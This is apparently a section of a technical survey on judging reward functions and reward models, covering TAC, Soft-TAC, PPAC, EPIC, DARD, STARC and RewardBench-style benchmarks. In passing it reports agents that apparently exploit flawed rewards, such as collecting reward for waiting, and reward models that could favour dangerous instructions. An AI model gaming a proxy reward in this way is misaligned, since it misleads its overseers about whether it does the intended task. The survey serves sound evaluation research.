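The score is Kendall's tau-b, the version of Kendall's tau with a correction for ties:

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)).

In the driving example with a crash return of −50, the reward function orders five of the six pairs as the person does. The score is (5 − 1)/√(6 × 6), or about 0.67.

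A tie lowers the score less than a reversal does. With a crash return of −90, the gamble and the parked car tie, and the score is 5/√(6 × 5), or about 0.91. A reward function that orders half the pairs correctly and ties on the other half scores √0.5, or about 0.71, while one that orders 80% correctly and reverses 20% scores only 0.6. Reward functions that only separate success from failure can therefore score well despite their many ties. The all-zero reward function has no score, because every pair ties and the formula divides by zero.

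All pairs count equally, wherever they are in the ranking. Suppose the parked car had a return of 11 instead of 0. The car would then never leave its parking space, but the only reversed pair would be the safe drive and the parked car, so the score would again be 0.67.

TAC detects the original error only if the options include the gamble, because the three single trajectories alone give a score of 1. TAC can handle distributions over trajectories, but people find it easier to compare video clips of single trajectories, and both user studies of TAC used single trajectories.

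TAC can also compare two reward functions without a person. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* got its score of 0.60 on the cheetah task this way, by comparing its learned reward function with the simulator's own. A rival method scored 0.88 on that task, but the paper's method scored 0.63 on a task where a simulated humanoid has to stand up, and the best rival scored 0.35.

### When harmless changes leave the score alone

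TAC depends only on which return is higher, so multiplying all rewards by a positive constant doesn't change it. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change it either if the task never ends.

Potential-based shaping lowers each expected return by the average potential of the starting state, so it can reverse the ranking of two trajectory distributions with different starting states. In the earlier example, the direct trips of two and four blocks have returns of −2 and −4. A potential of 3 at the shorter trip's starting junction and 0 everywhere else would lower that trip's return to −5 and leave the longer trip's at −4.

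Muslimani and colleagues prove that in a never-ending task, TAC is unchanged by every possible shaping if and only if the two sides of each comparison have the same distribution of starting states. They therefore started every trajectory in their user study from the same cell.

The guarantee is weaker for recorded runs because they end. After 200 steps with γ = 0.99, the potential of the last state still has a weight of 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13, so shaping can reverse the order of two runs with nearly equal returns. Adding a constant to every reward can also change the order of runs that differ in length, as in Knox's grid.

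Even without these complications, a change that is harmless for policies can lower TAC. With the bonus for a green light and the penalty for a red one, a lucky run ranks above an unlucky one, but a person might consider the two runs equally good.

### Choosing a reward function with and without the score

In a 2025 study, Muslimani and colleagues tested whether TAC helps people choose between reward functions. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners watched video clips of 12 trajectories in the 4 × 4 Hungry-Thirsty grid and saw an "expert" ranking of them by number of fed steps. They then made 12 choices, each time picking the better of two reward functions. For a third of the choices they saw only the reward functions, for another third they also saw each function's TAC, and for the rest they saw the TAC and a plot of how the rankings differed.

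A choice counted as successful if agents trained with the chosen reward function did better than agents trained with the other. To avoid favouring one kind of learner, the researchers averaged over three learning algorithms and many settings.

| Information about the reward functions | Success rate | Workload, from 1 to 7 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The functions only | 0.65 | 3.19 | 661 seconds |
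| Functions and TAC | 0.93 | 1.96 | 334 seconds |
| Functions, TAC and plot | 0.95 | 1.83 | 393 seconds |

The improvements in success and workload were statistically significant, but the time savings were not, and they exclude the time an expert would need to rank the trajectories. Without the score, six of the 11 participants did no better than chance, while three others made no mistakes and were faster than when they had the score and the plot.

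The choices were also mostly between a usable function and a nearly useless one. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained with the better function averaged 30 to 52 fed steps, and agents trained with the other averaged fewer than two. The study therefore shows that TAC helps people avoid bad reward functions, but it gives little evidence about whether TAC helps them choose between two decent ones.

Four of the pairs included [−0.05, 0.2, 1, 1], the function that misranked poor runs in the earlier examples. This function still rewards eating more than waiting. A run with 75 fed steps and 40 hungry and thirsty ones gets 90, while waiting beside the water for 200 steps gets about 35. Yet agents trained with it averaged 1.6 fed steps, compared with 52 for [−0.5, −0.5, 10, 10]. They may have learned to collect the 0.2 per step for waiting, although the study doesn't describe what they did. If so,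 they failed because of how the function rewards poor behaviour, even though it gives good behaviour a higher total reward.

### Tuning weights for a lunar lander

Participants in the 2025 study only chose between finished reward functions. In January 2026, Muslimani and colleagues gave eleven new participants the harder task of designing a reward function for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that must land between two flags. They adjusted eight weights, including those for distance to the pad, tilt, engine use and crashing.

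One of the researchers acted as the expert and compared 148 pairs of clips, of which participants saw 15. After each adjustment, all participants saw the return of both trajectories in every pair. Six of them also saw the TAC. The researchers then trained agents with each participant's final weights.

Agents trained with weights from the six participants who had the score landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the five who didn't. The average workload rating was 2.81 with the score and 4.07 without it. The score saved less effort than these ratings suggest, since participants still adjusted their weights 44 times on average with it and 50 times without it.

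The difference in landings comes from only eleven people. Of the five without the score, four had a success rate of 0% and one reached 99%. Of the six with it, three had rates of at least 99%, and the others had 60%, 17% and 0%. The p-value of 0.042 is from a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement. A two-sided test would give about twice that, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

TAC also didn't fully predict which weights would work. One participant's function scored 0.68 and never produced a landing on the pad, while another scored 0.62 and always did. A third function gave a reward of 1,000 for a safe landing and no other reward. It scored 0.73 but succeeded in only 17% of attempts, probably because an untrained agent rarely lands safely and so has little to learn from.

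*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) reached a similar conclusion in a racing game, where it tested TAC as a low-compute filter for discarding reward functions before training. TAC needed about 100 comparisons to predict clearly better than chance which trained agents the judge would prefer.

### The comparison neither study made

Neither user study compared a score based on the whole range of behaviour with one based only on high-return behaviour. In the Hungry-Thirsty study, every score came from the same 12 trajectories, which included poor, middling and good runs. In the Lunar Lander study, both groups saw the same 15 pairs, and the expert's full set included pairs of failures, such as one where the expert preferred a lander that crashed quickly to one that wasted fuel hovering before it crashed.

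The studies therefore show that a summary of agreement is useful, but they don't show that including poor runs made it more useful. Participants without TAC had the same trajectories and preferences, and in Lunar Lander they could also see which pairs were wrong. A direct test would give one group a score based on runs from the full range and another group a score based on the same number of good runs, then compare the trained agents.

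The closest existing evidence comes from *Rewarding DINO* (2026), which trains a model to predict rewards from images and reports Kendall's tau separately for expert and random behaviour. The rankings compare consecutive moments within a run, not whole runs. Agreement was much worse on random behaviour, even though the training data included both kinds. *Rewarding DINO* attributes this to smaller differences in reward between moments of random behaviour, but notes that an agent learning from scratch starts by behaving randomly.

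TAC can miss errors in the rewards for individual states because it uses only the total reward for each run. *LEMUR* (2026) compares several ways of learning rewards for tasks with more than one objective. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, a rival method had a higher TAC than LEMUR, even though the rival's rewards for individual states matched the true rewards much less closely. An agent learns from rewards at each step, so a correct ranking of whole runs may not be enough to teach it efficiently.

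### Training a reward function to raise its own score

Adjusting weights by hand more than 40 times is tedious, so Muslimani and colleagues also tried to automate it. Most training methods make small changes in whichever direction improves a score, but TAC doesn't change at all until some pair switches order. They replaced it with a smooth approximation, *Soft-TAC*:

average of y × tanh(α(G(τ₁) − G(τ₂))).

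Here G is the return under the learned reward function, and y is 1 if the person prefers trajectory τ₁ and −1 if they prefer τ₂. Tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. With α = 1, a pair that the reward function ranks correctly with a gap of 3 in return adds 0.995 to the sum, a tie adds nothing, and a pair ranked wrongly with the same gap subtracts 0.995. As α grows, tanh approaches a step and Soft-TAC approaches TAC, as long as there are no ties.

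The usual alternative is *cross-entropy*, which uses the gap in return to predict how likely the person is to prefer each trajectory and penalises confident mistakes heavily. If the returns put a pair in the wrong order by 3, cross-entropy pushes towards the correct order with a strength of about 0.95, while Soft-TAC pushes with a strength of only 0.01.

Labels that the reward function strongly contradicts have little influence under Soft-TAC, which is useful if those labels are wrong. In a small demonstration with one weight and five labels, one of them false, the false label kept pulling the weight back under cross-entropy but soon lost its influence under Soft-TAC. However, the method can't distinguish such a label from a true one that is contradicted just as strongly. If a reward function starts out ranking a crash well above staying parked, Soft-TAC does little to correct it, even though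 the few correct labels about crashes could be the most important in the data.

Muslimani and colleagues prove two results for the limit as α approaches infinity, assuming that some available reward function fits all the true preferences. With correct labels, a reward function minimizes the loss exactly when it ranks every compared pair as the person does. With noisy labels, the same reward functions remain best on average, provided that each label is more likely to be right than wrong. But the gradient used for training vanishes in that limit. The experiments used α = 1, so the theorems don't strictly apply to them.

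| Task and measure | Soft-TAC | Cross-entropy | Task's standard reward function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, share of landings on the pad | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Reacher, final return | −23.3 | −30.6 | −3.5 |
| Hopper, final return | 1,011 | 991 | 2,540 |
| Gran Turismo 7, lap time in seconds | 270.7 | 277.7 | 276.0 |

In the first three tasks, the differences between Soft-TAC and cross-entropy could be due to chance, and both methods did much worse than the standard reward function. Soft-TAC was clearly better in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. The training data were 1,429 pairs of laps compared by time, so the labels were correct. But the reward function had only one adjustable weight, for progress along the track, and couldn't fit every pair. Under cross-entropy, the pairs it couldn't fit kept the weight at 0.5. Those pairs had little effect under Soft-TAC, which raised the weight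 to 7.

Soft-TAC also learned reward functions for two driving styles, aggressive and timid, from 118 comparisons. The aggressive agents collided and left the track far more often than the timid ones, but finished in better positions. None of these experiments measured whether the learned reward functions were accurate on poor behaviour as well as good.

### A ladder of policies

TAC needs someone to compare a wide range of behaviour. Wang and colleagues try to generate this range automatically with the *Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient* (PPAC), presented at AAAI 2026. Their method starts with pairs of trajectories, one preferred and one rejected, and builds a series of policies that leads from the rejected behaviour to the preferred one.

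It first estimates the expert's action values from the preferred trajectories. The value Q(s, a) is the expected true return after taking action a in state s and then behaving like the expert. It then trains a policy to imitate the rejected trajectories. This policy is the bottom rung of the ladder. Each further rung comes from the update

new probability of a in s is proportional to old probability × e^(Q(s, a)/α),

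which moves the policy towards actions that the expert would value. Wang and colleagues prove that if the action values are exact, every update raises the true return from every state until the policy matches the expert. Nobody needs to know the true reward function. The tester runs each policy in the environment, ranks the policies by their returns under the proxy, and measures how well this ranking matches the order of the ladder. The measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which, like Kendall's tau, runs from −1 to 1.

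The three-action task shows what the intermediate rungs add. The proxy again swaps the true rewards for the corner (5) and the wall (−50), and going home is worth 10 under both. Suppose the rejected policy goes home on 20% of trips and splits the rest equally between the corner and the wall. With α = 20, the ladder looks like this:

| Rung | Home / corner / wall | True return | Return under the proxy |
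|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected policy | 20% / 40% / 40% | −16 | −16 |
| After one update | 38% / 59% / 4% | 4.8 | −25.4 |
| After two updates | 45% / 55% / 0.2% | 7.1 | −22.8 |
| Expert | 100% / 0% / 0% | 10 | 10 |

The proxy correctly ranks the expert above the rejected policy, so comparing only those two would not reveal a problem. But the first update replaces most of the collisions with stops at the corner, and the proxy scores the result lower. The proxy's ranking of the four policies has a correlation of only 0.4 with the true ranking.

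Wang and colleagues tested PPAC on DoorKey, where an agent must fetch a key to reach a goal, and on the simulated cheetah. They applied each measure to the true reward function, a shaped version of it, two versions with a bonus for an unwanted second goal, and an uninformative reward function.

| Reward function | TAC, both tasks | PPAC, DoorKey | PPAC, cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
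| Shaped | 1 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Small bonus for a second goal | 1 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Large bonus for a second goal | 1 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Uninformative | −1 | −0.94 | −0.93 |

PPAC ranked the reward functions in the expected order, while TAC detected only the uninformative one. But the comparison is unfair to TAC. Each pair contained one expert run and one run by a half-trained agent, with five pairs for each DoorKey task and 50 for the cheetah, and even a rather bad reward function can rank the expert run higher. TAC might have done much better on a varied set of trajectories.

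The ladder also doesn't cover the whole range. Its lowest rung was the half-trained agent, so the experiments didn't test how the reward functions rank very poor behaviour. If the rejected policy in the three-action task had never hit the wall, no rung would have included a collision, and the swapped proxy's preference for the wall would not have affected its score.

PPAC also assumes that all the preferred trajectories come from one expert who is optimal under the true reward. This rules out many ordinary preference datasets. In some pairs in the Lunar Lander data, the preferred trajectory is just the quicker of two crashes, and PPAC would treat that crash as expert behaviour. Even with a real expert, action values estimated from a few trajectories may be inaccurate, which could put the rungs in the wrong order. Wang and colleagues describe a high PPAC as necessary for a good reward function,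 but sufficient only for behaviour that the trajectories cover.

### Distances from a true reward function

If the true reward function is available, as in many simulators, the tester can compare it with the proxy directly. Three measures do this without training an agent. Each removes harmless differences between the two reward functions, then measures how far apart they are.

The oldest, the *Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison* (EPIC), comes from Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. Their motivation was the kind of error in the three-action task, which stays hidden until the best option is out of reach. EPIC replaces each reward R(s, a, s′) with

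R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where the capital letters are states and actions drawn at random. Potential-based shaping changes the average by exactly the opposite of what it adds to the first term, so it cancels out. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted reward functions over a broad sample of transitions (steps from one state to another). The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 to 1.

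Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret of optimising one reward function instead of the other is at most

16K × size of the true reward function × distance / (1 − γ).

The number K is larger if the sample under-represents transitions that the optimal policies make. The bound holds even if the environment changes, as long as the sample covers the new behaviour, but it can be very loose. With 100 states, 4 actions and an evenly spread sample, K could be as large as 40,000. If γ is 0.99, the bound then multiplies the distance by 64 million. The theorem guarantees that regret vanishes as the distance approaches zero, but the bound may be too loose to be useful at a distance of 0.1.

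The random draws also create a practical problem, because EPIC evaluates the reward for moving between any two states, including physically impossible moves. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. The training data contain no such event, so a learned reward function may give it any value. Their *Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance* (DARD) uses a model of the environment to draw next states that are at least nearly possible. In simulated navigation and robot-arm tasks, it predicted the performance of trained policies better than EPIC did. DARD suits environments whose physics will stay the same, but Wulfe and colleagues do not prove a bound on regret.

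Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances with stronger guarantees. Besides shaping, these distances ignore the movement of reward between the possible outcomes of an action, so the bonus for a green light no longer matters. One version picks any fixed policy, such as acting at random, and replaces each reward with the average of

R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′)

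over the possible next states s′, where V is the expected return of that fixed policy. It then divides each reward function by its overall size and measures the distance between the results. With the ordinary geometric distance, 0 means that the two functions rank all policies identically, 2 means that the rankings are exactly opposite, and unrelated functions are about 1.4 apart.

In the three-action task, this means subtracting the average reward of the three actions from each reward and then rescaling. The proxy with the corner and the wall swapped has a distance of about 1.65, even though its optimal action is correct.

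Skalse and colleagues prove that a small STARC distance limits the damage for any two policies, good or bad. If the proxy ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁, then

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U × (highest J − lowest J) × distance,

where J is the true expected return and U is a constant for the environment. They also prove a lower bound, so a large distance means that the proxy misranks some pair of policies with a large difference in true return. That pair may never matter to an agent. The swapped proxy is far from the true reward function, but an agent that can always go home loses nothing by optimising it.

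A small distance can also be misleading, because the bound is relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. In the driving example, a true crash return of −990 and a proxy return of −50 give a STARC distance of only about 0.15. Yet under the proxy, driving scores better than parking up to a crash risk of nearly one in six, while the person accepts only one in 100. At the proxy's limit, driving instead of parking lowers the person's return by about 157 points. A passenger would consider that a serious mistake, even though it is small relative to the 1,000 points between a safe drive and a certain crash.

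Skalse and colleagues compared the three measures on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable version of STARC. They measured regret only for optimal policies, so the results don't show how well the distances predict losses from poor policies.

In larger environments, the tester has to estimate the distance from samples, and the errors can be large. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated STARC distance between a reward function and a shaped version of it was about 0.9, but the true distance is 0. The estimates were 1.4 for an unrelated function and 1.7 for an opposite one, so they still ranked the three functions correctly. Wang and colleagues had the same problem on DoorKey, where they estimated 1.3 for the shaped function.

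| Measure | What the tester needs | Behaviour it covers | Guarantee about regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAC | A person's comparisons | The compared pairs | None |
| PPAC | Trajectories from an optimal expert and a worse policy, and an environment to run policies in | Policies between those two | None |
| EPIC | The true reward function and a broad sample of transitions | Sampled transitions, even impossible ones | Upper bound, even if the environment changes |
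| DARD | The true reward function and a model of the environment | Transitions that are possible or nearly so | None proved |
| STARC | The true reward function and samples from the environment | All policies in one environment | Upper and lower bounds for any two policies |

A designer without the true reward function can still use the distances in a limited way. Gleave and colleagues suggest building a careful stand-in once, such as a reward function learned from a very large set of human judgments. If the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward function by EPIC, and a new proxy is within 0.1 of the stand-in, then the proxy is within 0.15 of the true reward function. But someone has to establish the 0.05 first, and the designer can't measure it directly without the true reward function.

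They also suggest grouping reward functions learned by different methods and trusting the largest group. This can expose a mistake that only one method makes, but not one that all the methods share, such as a low crash penalty learned from data with hardly any crashes.

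## Which trajectories should an assessment include, and how should its score be read?

Data with hardly any crashes can't show that a crash penalty is too small. A TAC score has the same weakness, because it depends on which trajectories the person compares. Muslimani and colleagues (2025) therefore recommend using trajectories that show qualitatively different behaviour. If the trajectories all come from one small region of states and actions, the score may miss errors elsewhere.

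### Runs from half-trained agents

For their own study in the Hungry-Thirsty grid, Muslimani and colleagues partly trained a set of agents and recorded how they behaved without exploration. They sorted the runs into low (1 to 29 fed steps), medium (30 to 59) and high (60 or more) bands, then drew four at random from each. An optimal policy averages about 96 fed steps, so the high band ranges from fairly good to nearly perfect runs.

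The bands guarantee that the sample includes poor runs, but not that it includes every important kind of poor run. The paper's main text describes agents trained with different reward functions, but its appendix states that the agents for this sample all learned from the true measure. When these agents do badly, it is because they haven't yet learned to find food and water. An agent with a misaligned reward function may do badly differently, for example by waiting beside the water because waiting earns reward. If the sample contains no run like that, TAC can't show that the reward function ranks it too high.

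Muslimani and colleagues also tested how many runs are enough. They calculated the TAC of 54 reward functions, 31 of them written by people and the rest mostly variants, from small samples of runs and from 1,200 runs. They measured how well the two sets of scores agreed using Kendall's tau, averaged over 50 samples of each size. The last column of the table converts tau into the share of pairs of reward functions that the two sets of scores rank in opposite orders, assuming no ties.

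| Runs in the sample | Pairs of runs | Agreement with 1,200 runs | Reward-function pairs in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 0.80 | 10% |
| 12 | 66 | 0.83 | 9% |
| 25 | 300 | 0.93 | 4% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 0.98 | 1% |

Twelve runs are usually enough to tell a good reward function from a useless one, but they are less reliable for choosing between two similar ones. Results varied between samples of 12, with a standard deviation of about 0.1. Moving to 25 runs more than halves the disagreement. It also raises the number of comparisons a person has to make from about 30 to about 85, if they sort the runs instead of comparing every pair.

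These figures come from one toy domain, and there are reasons not to expect similar ones elsewhere. Three counts are enough to calculate a run's undiscounted return under any of the domain's 54 reward functions, so a few runs can expose most differences between them. Lunar Lander's reward has eight weights, which leaves more room for errors. The toy domain's "expert" preferences also came from an exact count of fed steps, while real people make mistakes.

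The 1,200 runs came from the same sampling method as the small samples, so the high agreement shows only that a small sample resembles a large one. Both could leave out the same behaviour. Rare disasters also cannot happen in the grid. In a setting where one run in 100 ended in disaster, a random sample of 12 would miss these runs 89% of the time, and a sample of 100 would miss them 37% of the time.

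### The same score for different errors

Suppose a person ranks nine trajectories from best to worst, which gives 36 pairs to compare. One reward function reverses only the order of the bottom three trajectories, so it orders 33 pairs correctly and three incorrectly. Its TAC is (33 − 3)/36, or 0.83. Another reward function reverses only the top three and also scores 0.83.

A test that used only the three best trajectories would give the first reward function the highest possible score, 1, and the second the lowest, −1. A test that used only the three worst would reverse these scores. The table adds a third reward function, which ranks the worst trajectory first and leaves the others in order.

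| Error | Overall score | Within low band | Within middle band | Within high band | Low band against high band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom three reversed | 0.83 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Top three reversed | 0.83 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Worst moved to the top | 0.56 | −0.33 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |

The third reward function passes the high-return test perfectly, as did the proxy that moved the worst tenth of outputs to the top. Comparing the low and high bands reveals the error, because the function ranks the worst trajectory above the best ones in all three comparisons.

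An assessment should therefore report a score for each band and for each pair of bands. The overall score mostly reflects comparisons between bands, which make up 27 of the 36 pairs here and 48 of the 66 in the Hungry-Thirsty study. A reward function that separated the bands perfectly but ordered the trajectories within each band at random would average 0.75 here, which might look good.

The report should also give the number of pairs used to compute each score. With three trajectories in a band, a reward function that ranks them at random gets a perfect score one time in six. The report should also give the differences in quality within each band, if the tester can estimate them, because a band of nearly equal trajectories can produce a low score from errors that hardly matter, as with the Khandoker poster.

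### Choosing the comparisons

TAC weights every pair of trajectories equally, so the tester's choice of trajectories determines how much each kind of error affects the score. The sample should deliberately include four kinds of comparison.

An assessment should include the behaviour the agent produces during training, because it will differ from the starting policy's behaviour, which the tester can record beforehand. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, with a reward that estimates the probability that an answer is correct, and compared that reward with an answer key for all 25,600 answers in each training run. The typical gap between the estimated probability and the actual share of correct answers was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for another judge built on the same model. The gap stayed flat as the language model changed, and the average reward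 never exceeded the language model's true accuracy. Most tasks have no answer key, so a person would have to label a small sample at intervals instead.

An assessment should include trajectories with a high proxy return. Calculating proxy returns takes little compute, so a tester can score a large unlabelled pool and show a person only the highest-scoring trajectories. Envelope sampling, which revealed the invented vital signs in clinical notes, is a more refined version of this method. The tester should pair these trajectories with ordinary good ones, because the comparison can reveal a bad trajectory that the proxy ranks above good ones.

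A random sample will probably miss **rare disasters**, so the tester has to add them on purpose. Even then, an overall score can hide a mistake about them. Suppose one of 25 trajectories is a crash, and the reward function's only mistake is to rank it above staying parked. The reward function ranks 299 of the 300 pairs correctly, so its score is (299 − 1)/300, or 0.993. It makes more sense to list comparisons involving disasters separately and require the reward function to get all of them right.

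As the driving example showed, the sample needs distributions as well as single trajectories, so that risky mixtures can be compared with safe inaction. The tester can ask whether the person would rather leave the car parked than accept a crash risk of one in 10, one in 100 or one in 1,000. From the answers, the tester can roughly estimate the highest risk the person would accept and compare it with the reward function's break-even risk. Including the lowest risk helps to detect a crash penalty that is too large.

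The trajectories should also come from more than one environment. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, give an example of a robot whose user cares equally about a short path and a smooth one. One estimate of the user's reward function gives these features weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and another swaps the weights. When the robot heads for one goal, its best path under the first estimate gives the user a return 0.08 below the maximum, and its best path under the second gives a return 0.52 below. With a different goal, the shortfalls are 0.17 and zero. A test with only one of these goals would favour the estimate that does worse for the other.

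In simulations with randomly generated users and tasks, the average correlation between an estimate's results in training and test environments was 0.44 for robot navigation, 0.48 for driving and 0.80 for a robot arm serving drinks. These results concern only the best trajectory under each estimate, so relying on a single environment is risky even for someone who cares only about optimal behaviour.

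### Asking people to rank failures

Comparisons within a band are usually the hardest, because the trajectories are similar. Muslimani and colleagues (2026) allow for this in their theory of noisy labels, where a person easily tells very different trajectories apart but makes more mistakes on similar ones. Labelling is also tedious, and Muslimani and colleagues limited the Lunar Lander participants to 15 pairs of clips to avoid overwhelming them.

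Wrong labels lower the score of even a perfect reward function. Suppose a person is right about 95% of pairs between bands but only 75% of pairs within a band. A perfect reward function would then average 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 between bands and 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 within them. A tester who ignored the labelling errors might conclude that the reward function ranks failures badly. In general, if a person is right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent of the reward function's, the expected score is 2p − 1 times what it would be with correct labels.

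The tester can estimate p by asking some questions twice. If each answer independently has a 75% chance of being right, the two answers will match 62.5% of the time. Repeated questions won't reveal a mistake that the person makes consistently, so it helps to ask a second person too. Noise also increases the number of pairs needed. With 100 independent pairs in a band, the standard error is still about 0.09 when the true average is 0.5.

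People may also have no preference between two failures, and the tester should let them say so. If the person considers the bottom three of the nine trajectories equally bad, and the reward function orders them but gets everything else right, its TAC is

33 / √(33 × 36) ≈ 0.96.

The ties lower the score, as they did for the runs with no fed steps. Within the low band every pair is a tie, so there is no score, and the report should record only that the person was indifferent.

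A tester can save time by first sorting the clips into good, middling and bad piles. With 12 clips in three equal piles, this settles 48 of the 66 pairwise comparisons, leaving 18 within the piles. If the agent will rarely fail in use, the tester might spend most of the remaining effort on the good pile. If the agent will learn in real traffic, the bad pile needs at least as much attention.

### What reward-model benchmarks compare

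Benchmarks for language-model reward models depend on similar choices. *RewardBench* (2024) tests reward models on prompts that each come with one better and one worse answer, covering chat, reasoning and safety. Random guessing would pick the better answer half the time on average.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by setting one good answer against three bad ones, so guessing succeeds only a quarter of the time. Its 1,865 prompts cover six subjects. In five of them, the reward model must give the good answer the highest score.

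| Subject | Good answer | Bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Accurate | Contain errors, some made on request |
| Precise instructions | Meets an added rule, such as avoiding the letter u | Break the rule but are otherwise similar |
| Maths | Correct | Incorrect |
| Safety | Handles a risky request properly, for example by refusing | Comply with the request |
| Focus | Answers the question | Answer a slightly different question |
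| Ties | Any of several correct answers | Incorrect |

The benchmark does not test how a reward model ranks the bad answers against each other, though they range from nearly right to dangerous. One good answer and three bad ones make six pairs, and only the three pairs that include the good answer affect the result. Like the half-space test of Brown and colleagues, the benchmark compares the best option with everything else. A reward model could rank detailed instructions for something dangerous above a vague, useless reply without losing any points.

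The benchmark also provides little evidence about the top of the range, because it doesn't compare excellent answers with acceptable ones. Its Ties subject covers answers of equal quality. A reward model does well on that subject if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one and the gap between the two groups is larger than the differences among the correct answers.

Malik and colleagues report scores by subject, not by quality of answer. It would be feasible to cover the low end of the quality range too, by ranking the three bad answers to each of the 1,763 prompts outside the Ties subject against one another. This would add 5,289 pairs, but many of them might be close to ties, which would make the labels noisy.

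The source of the bad answers also matters. Malik and colleagues found that reward models had more trouble with factual errors that language models made naturally than with errors they made on request, so a tester who writes failures by hand may make the test too easy. On the safety questions, most recent models responded properly, so the team had to get bad answers from less safe models or by instructing models to misbehave. Those answers test the bottom of the range, but a well-behaved model in training might seldom produce similar ones.

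Other benchmarks choose their answers differently. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) introduced PPE, a larger collection with 18,593 prompts and 113,836 responses. Malik and colleagues describe part of PPE as people's votes between chatbot answers and the rest as questions with known solutions. The votes could include pairs of two good answers or two poor ones, which are left out when every pair must have one right answer and one wrong one. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* recommends comparing each good solution with several bad ones that closely resemble it. If the good and bad solutions look different, a reward model may pass by recognising a style instead of checking the mathematics.

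### Do benchmark scores predict what happens after training?

The answer depends on how developers use the reward model. In *best-of-N sampling*, a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one, which leaves the language model unchanged. Malik and colleagues tested this with 113 reward models and 16 answers per prompt, and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark scores and the quality of the chosen answers. They used a fairly weak language model because stronger ones gave so many correct answers that the choice of reward model made less difference.

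The results of training are much harder to predict. Malik and colleagues used PPO, a common policy gradient method, to train the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT with 17 reward models. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. The table shows four of the reward models.

| Reward model | Benchmark score | Result of best-of-16 | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, high score | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
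| Built on Tulu, moderate score | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Built on Tulu, trained on reversed preferences | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Built on Llama Instruct, highest score of the 17 | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

(The best-of-16 and PPO figures come from different sets of tasks, so they are comparable only within a column.)

The reward model with the highest benchmark score was also the best at choosing among 16 answers, yet training with it improved the language model by only 0.4 points. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the policy and the reward model being built on different base models. A similar but smaller problem arose when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO.

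Among the nine decent reward models without such a mismatch, benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but results after PPO ranged only from 59.5 to 60.7. The correlation across these nine is about −0.25, which means little when the PPO results are so close together. The benchmark did identify the very bad reward models, but these had learned from preferences that the researchers had deliberately reversed, and a developer is unlikely to need a benchmark to reject such models.

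Other studies also found weak links between reward models' test scores and results after training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reports that, among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse results after training. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a weak positive correlation, and reward models with similar accuracy led to different outcomes. It also found that, when building a test set on a fixed budget, adding answers to each prompt was more effective than adding prompts. With 1,000 answers, two per prompt give 500 pairs, while four per prompt give 1,500 and can cover more of the quality range for each question.

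Specialised benchmarks have had mixed success. *PRMB* (2026) tests reward models on long counselling conversations, and *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether they can account for individual users' preferences. The table compares these benchmarks' results with those of *RewardBench 2* and two other collections of preferences, HelpSteer3 and PPE. The last four rows come from *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

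| Benchmark | What it had to predict | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2, general tasks | Best-of-16 | 0.87 |
| RewardBench 2, counselling | Best-of-N | 0.63 |
| PRMB, counselling | Best-of-N | 0.70 |
| Personalized RewardBench | Best-of-N | 0.26 |
| Personalized RewardBench | PPO | 0.37 |
| RewardBench 2 | Training | 0.38 |
| HelpSteer3 | Training | 0.37 |
| PPE, human preferences | Training | 0.22 |
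| The same three, with reasons also checked | Training | 0.92 to 0.96 |

These figures come from different kinds of correlation and different reward models, so small gaps between them mean little. For instance, PRMB's advantage over RewardBench 2 in counselling could easily be due to chance. The overall pattern fits the theory of Shang and colleagues, since a fixed benchmark does not account for the policy being trained.

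Lai and colleagues studied reward models that write out reasoning before choosing an answer. Two of these, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, scored within one percentage point of each other on all three benchmarks. Training the same language model with each one raised the reward, but the language model improved with Qwen3-14B and deteriorated badly with RRM-32B.

The models differed in their reasons, with RRM-32B giving unsound ones for 59% of its correct choices on HelpSteer3, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. In one of the paper's examples, a user is upset about a presentation that went badly. A reward model correctly prefers a sympathetic answer to a clinical one, but its reason is that the sympathetic answer has bullet points. Training on such judgments could teach a language model to use bullet points instead of sympathy.

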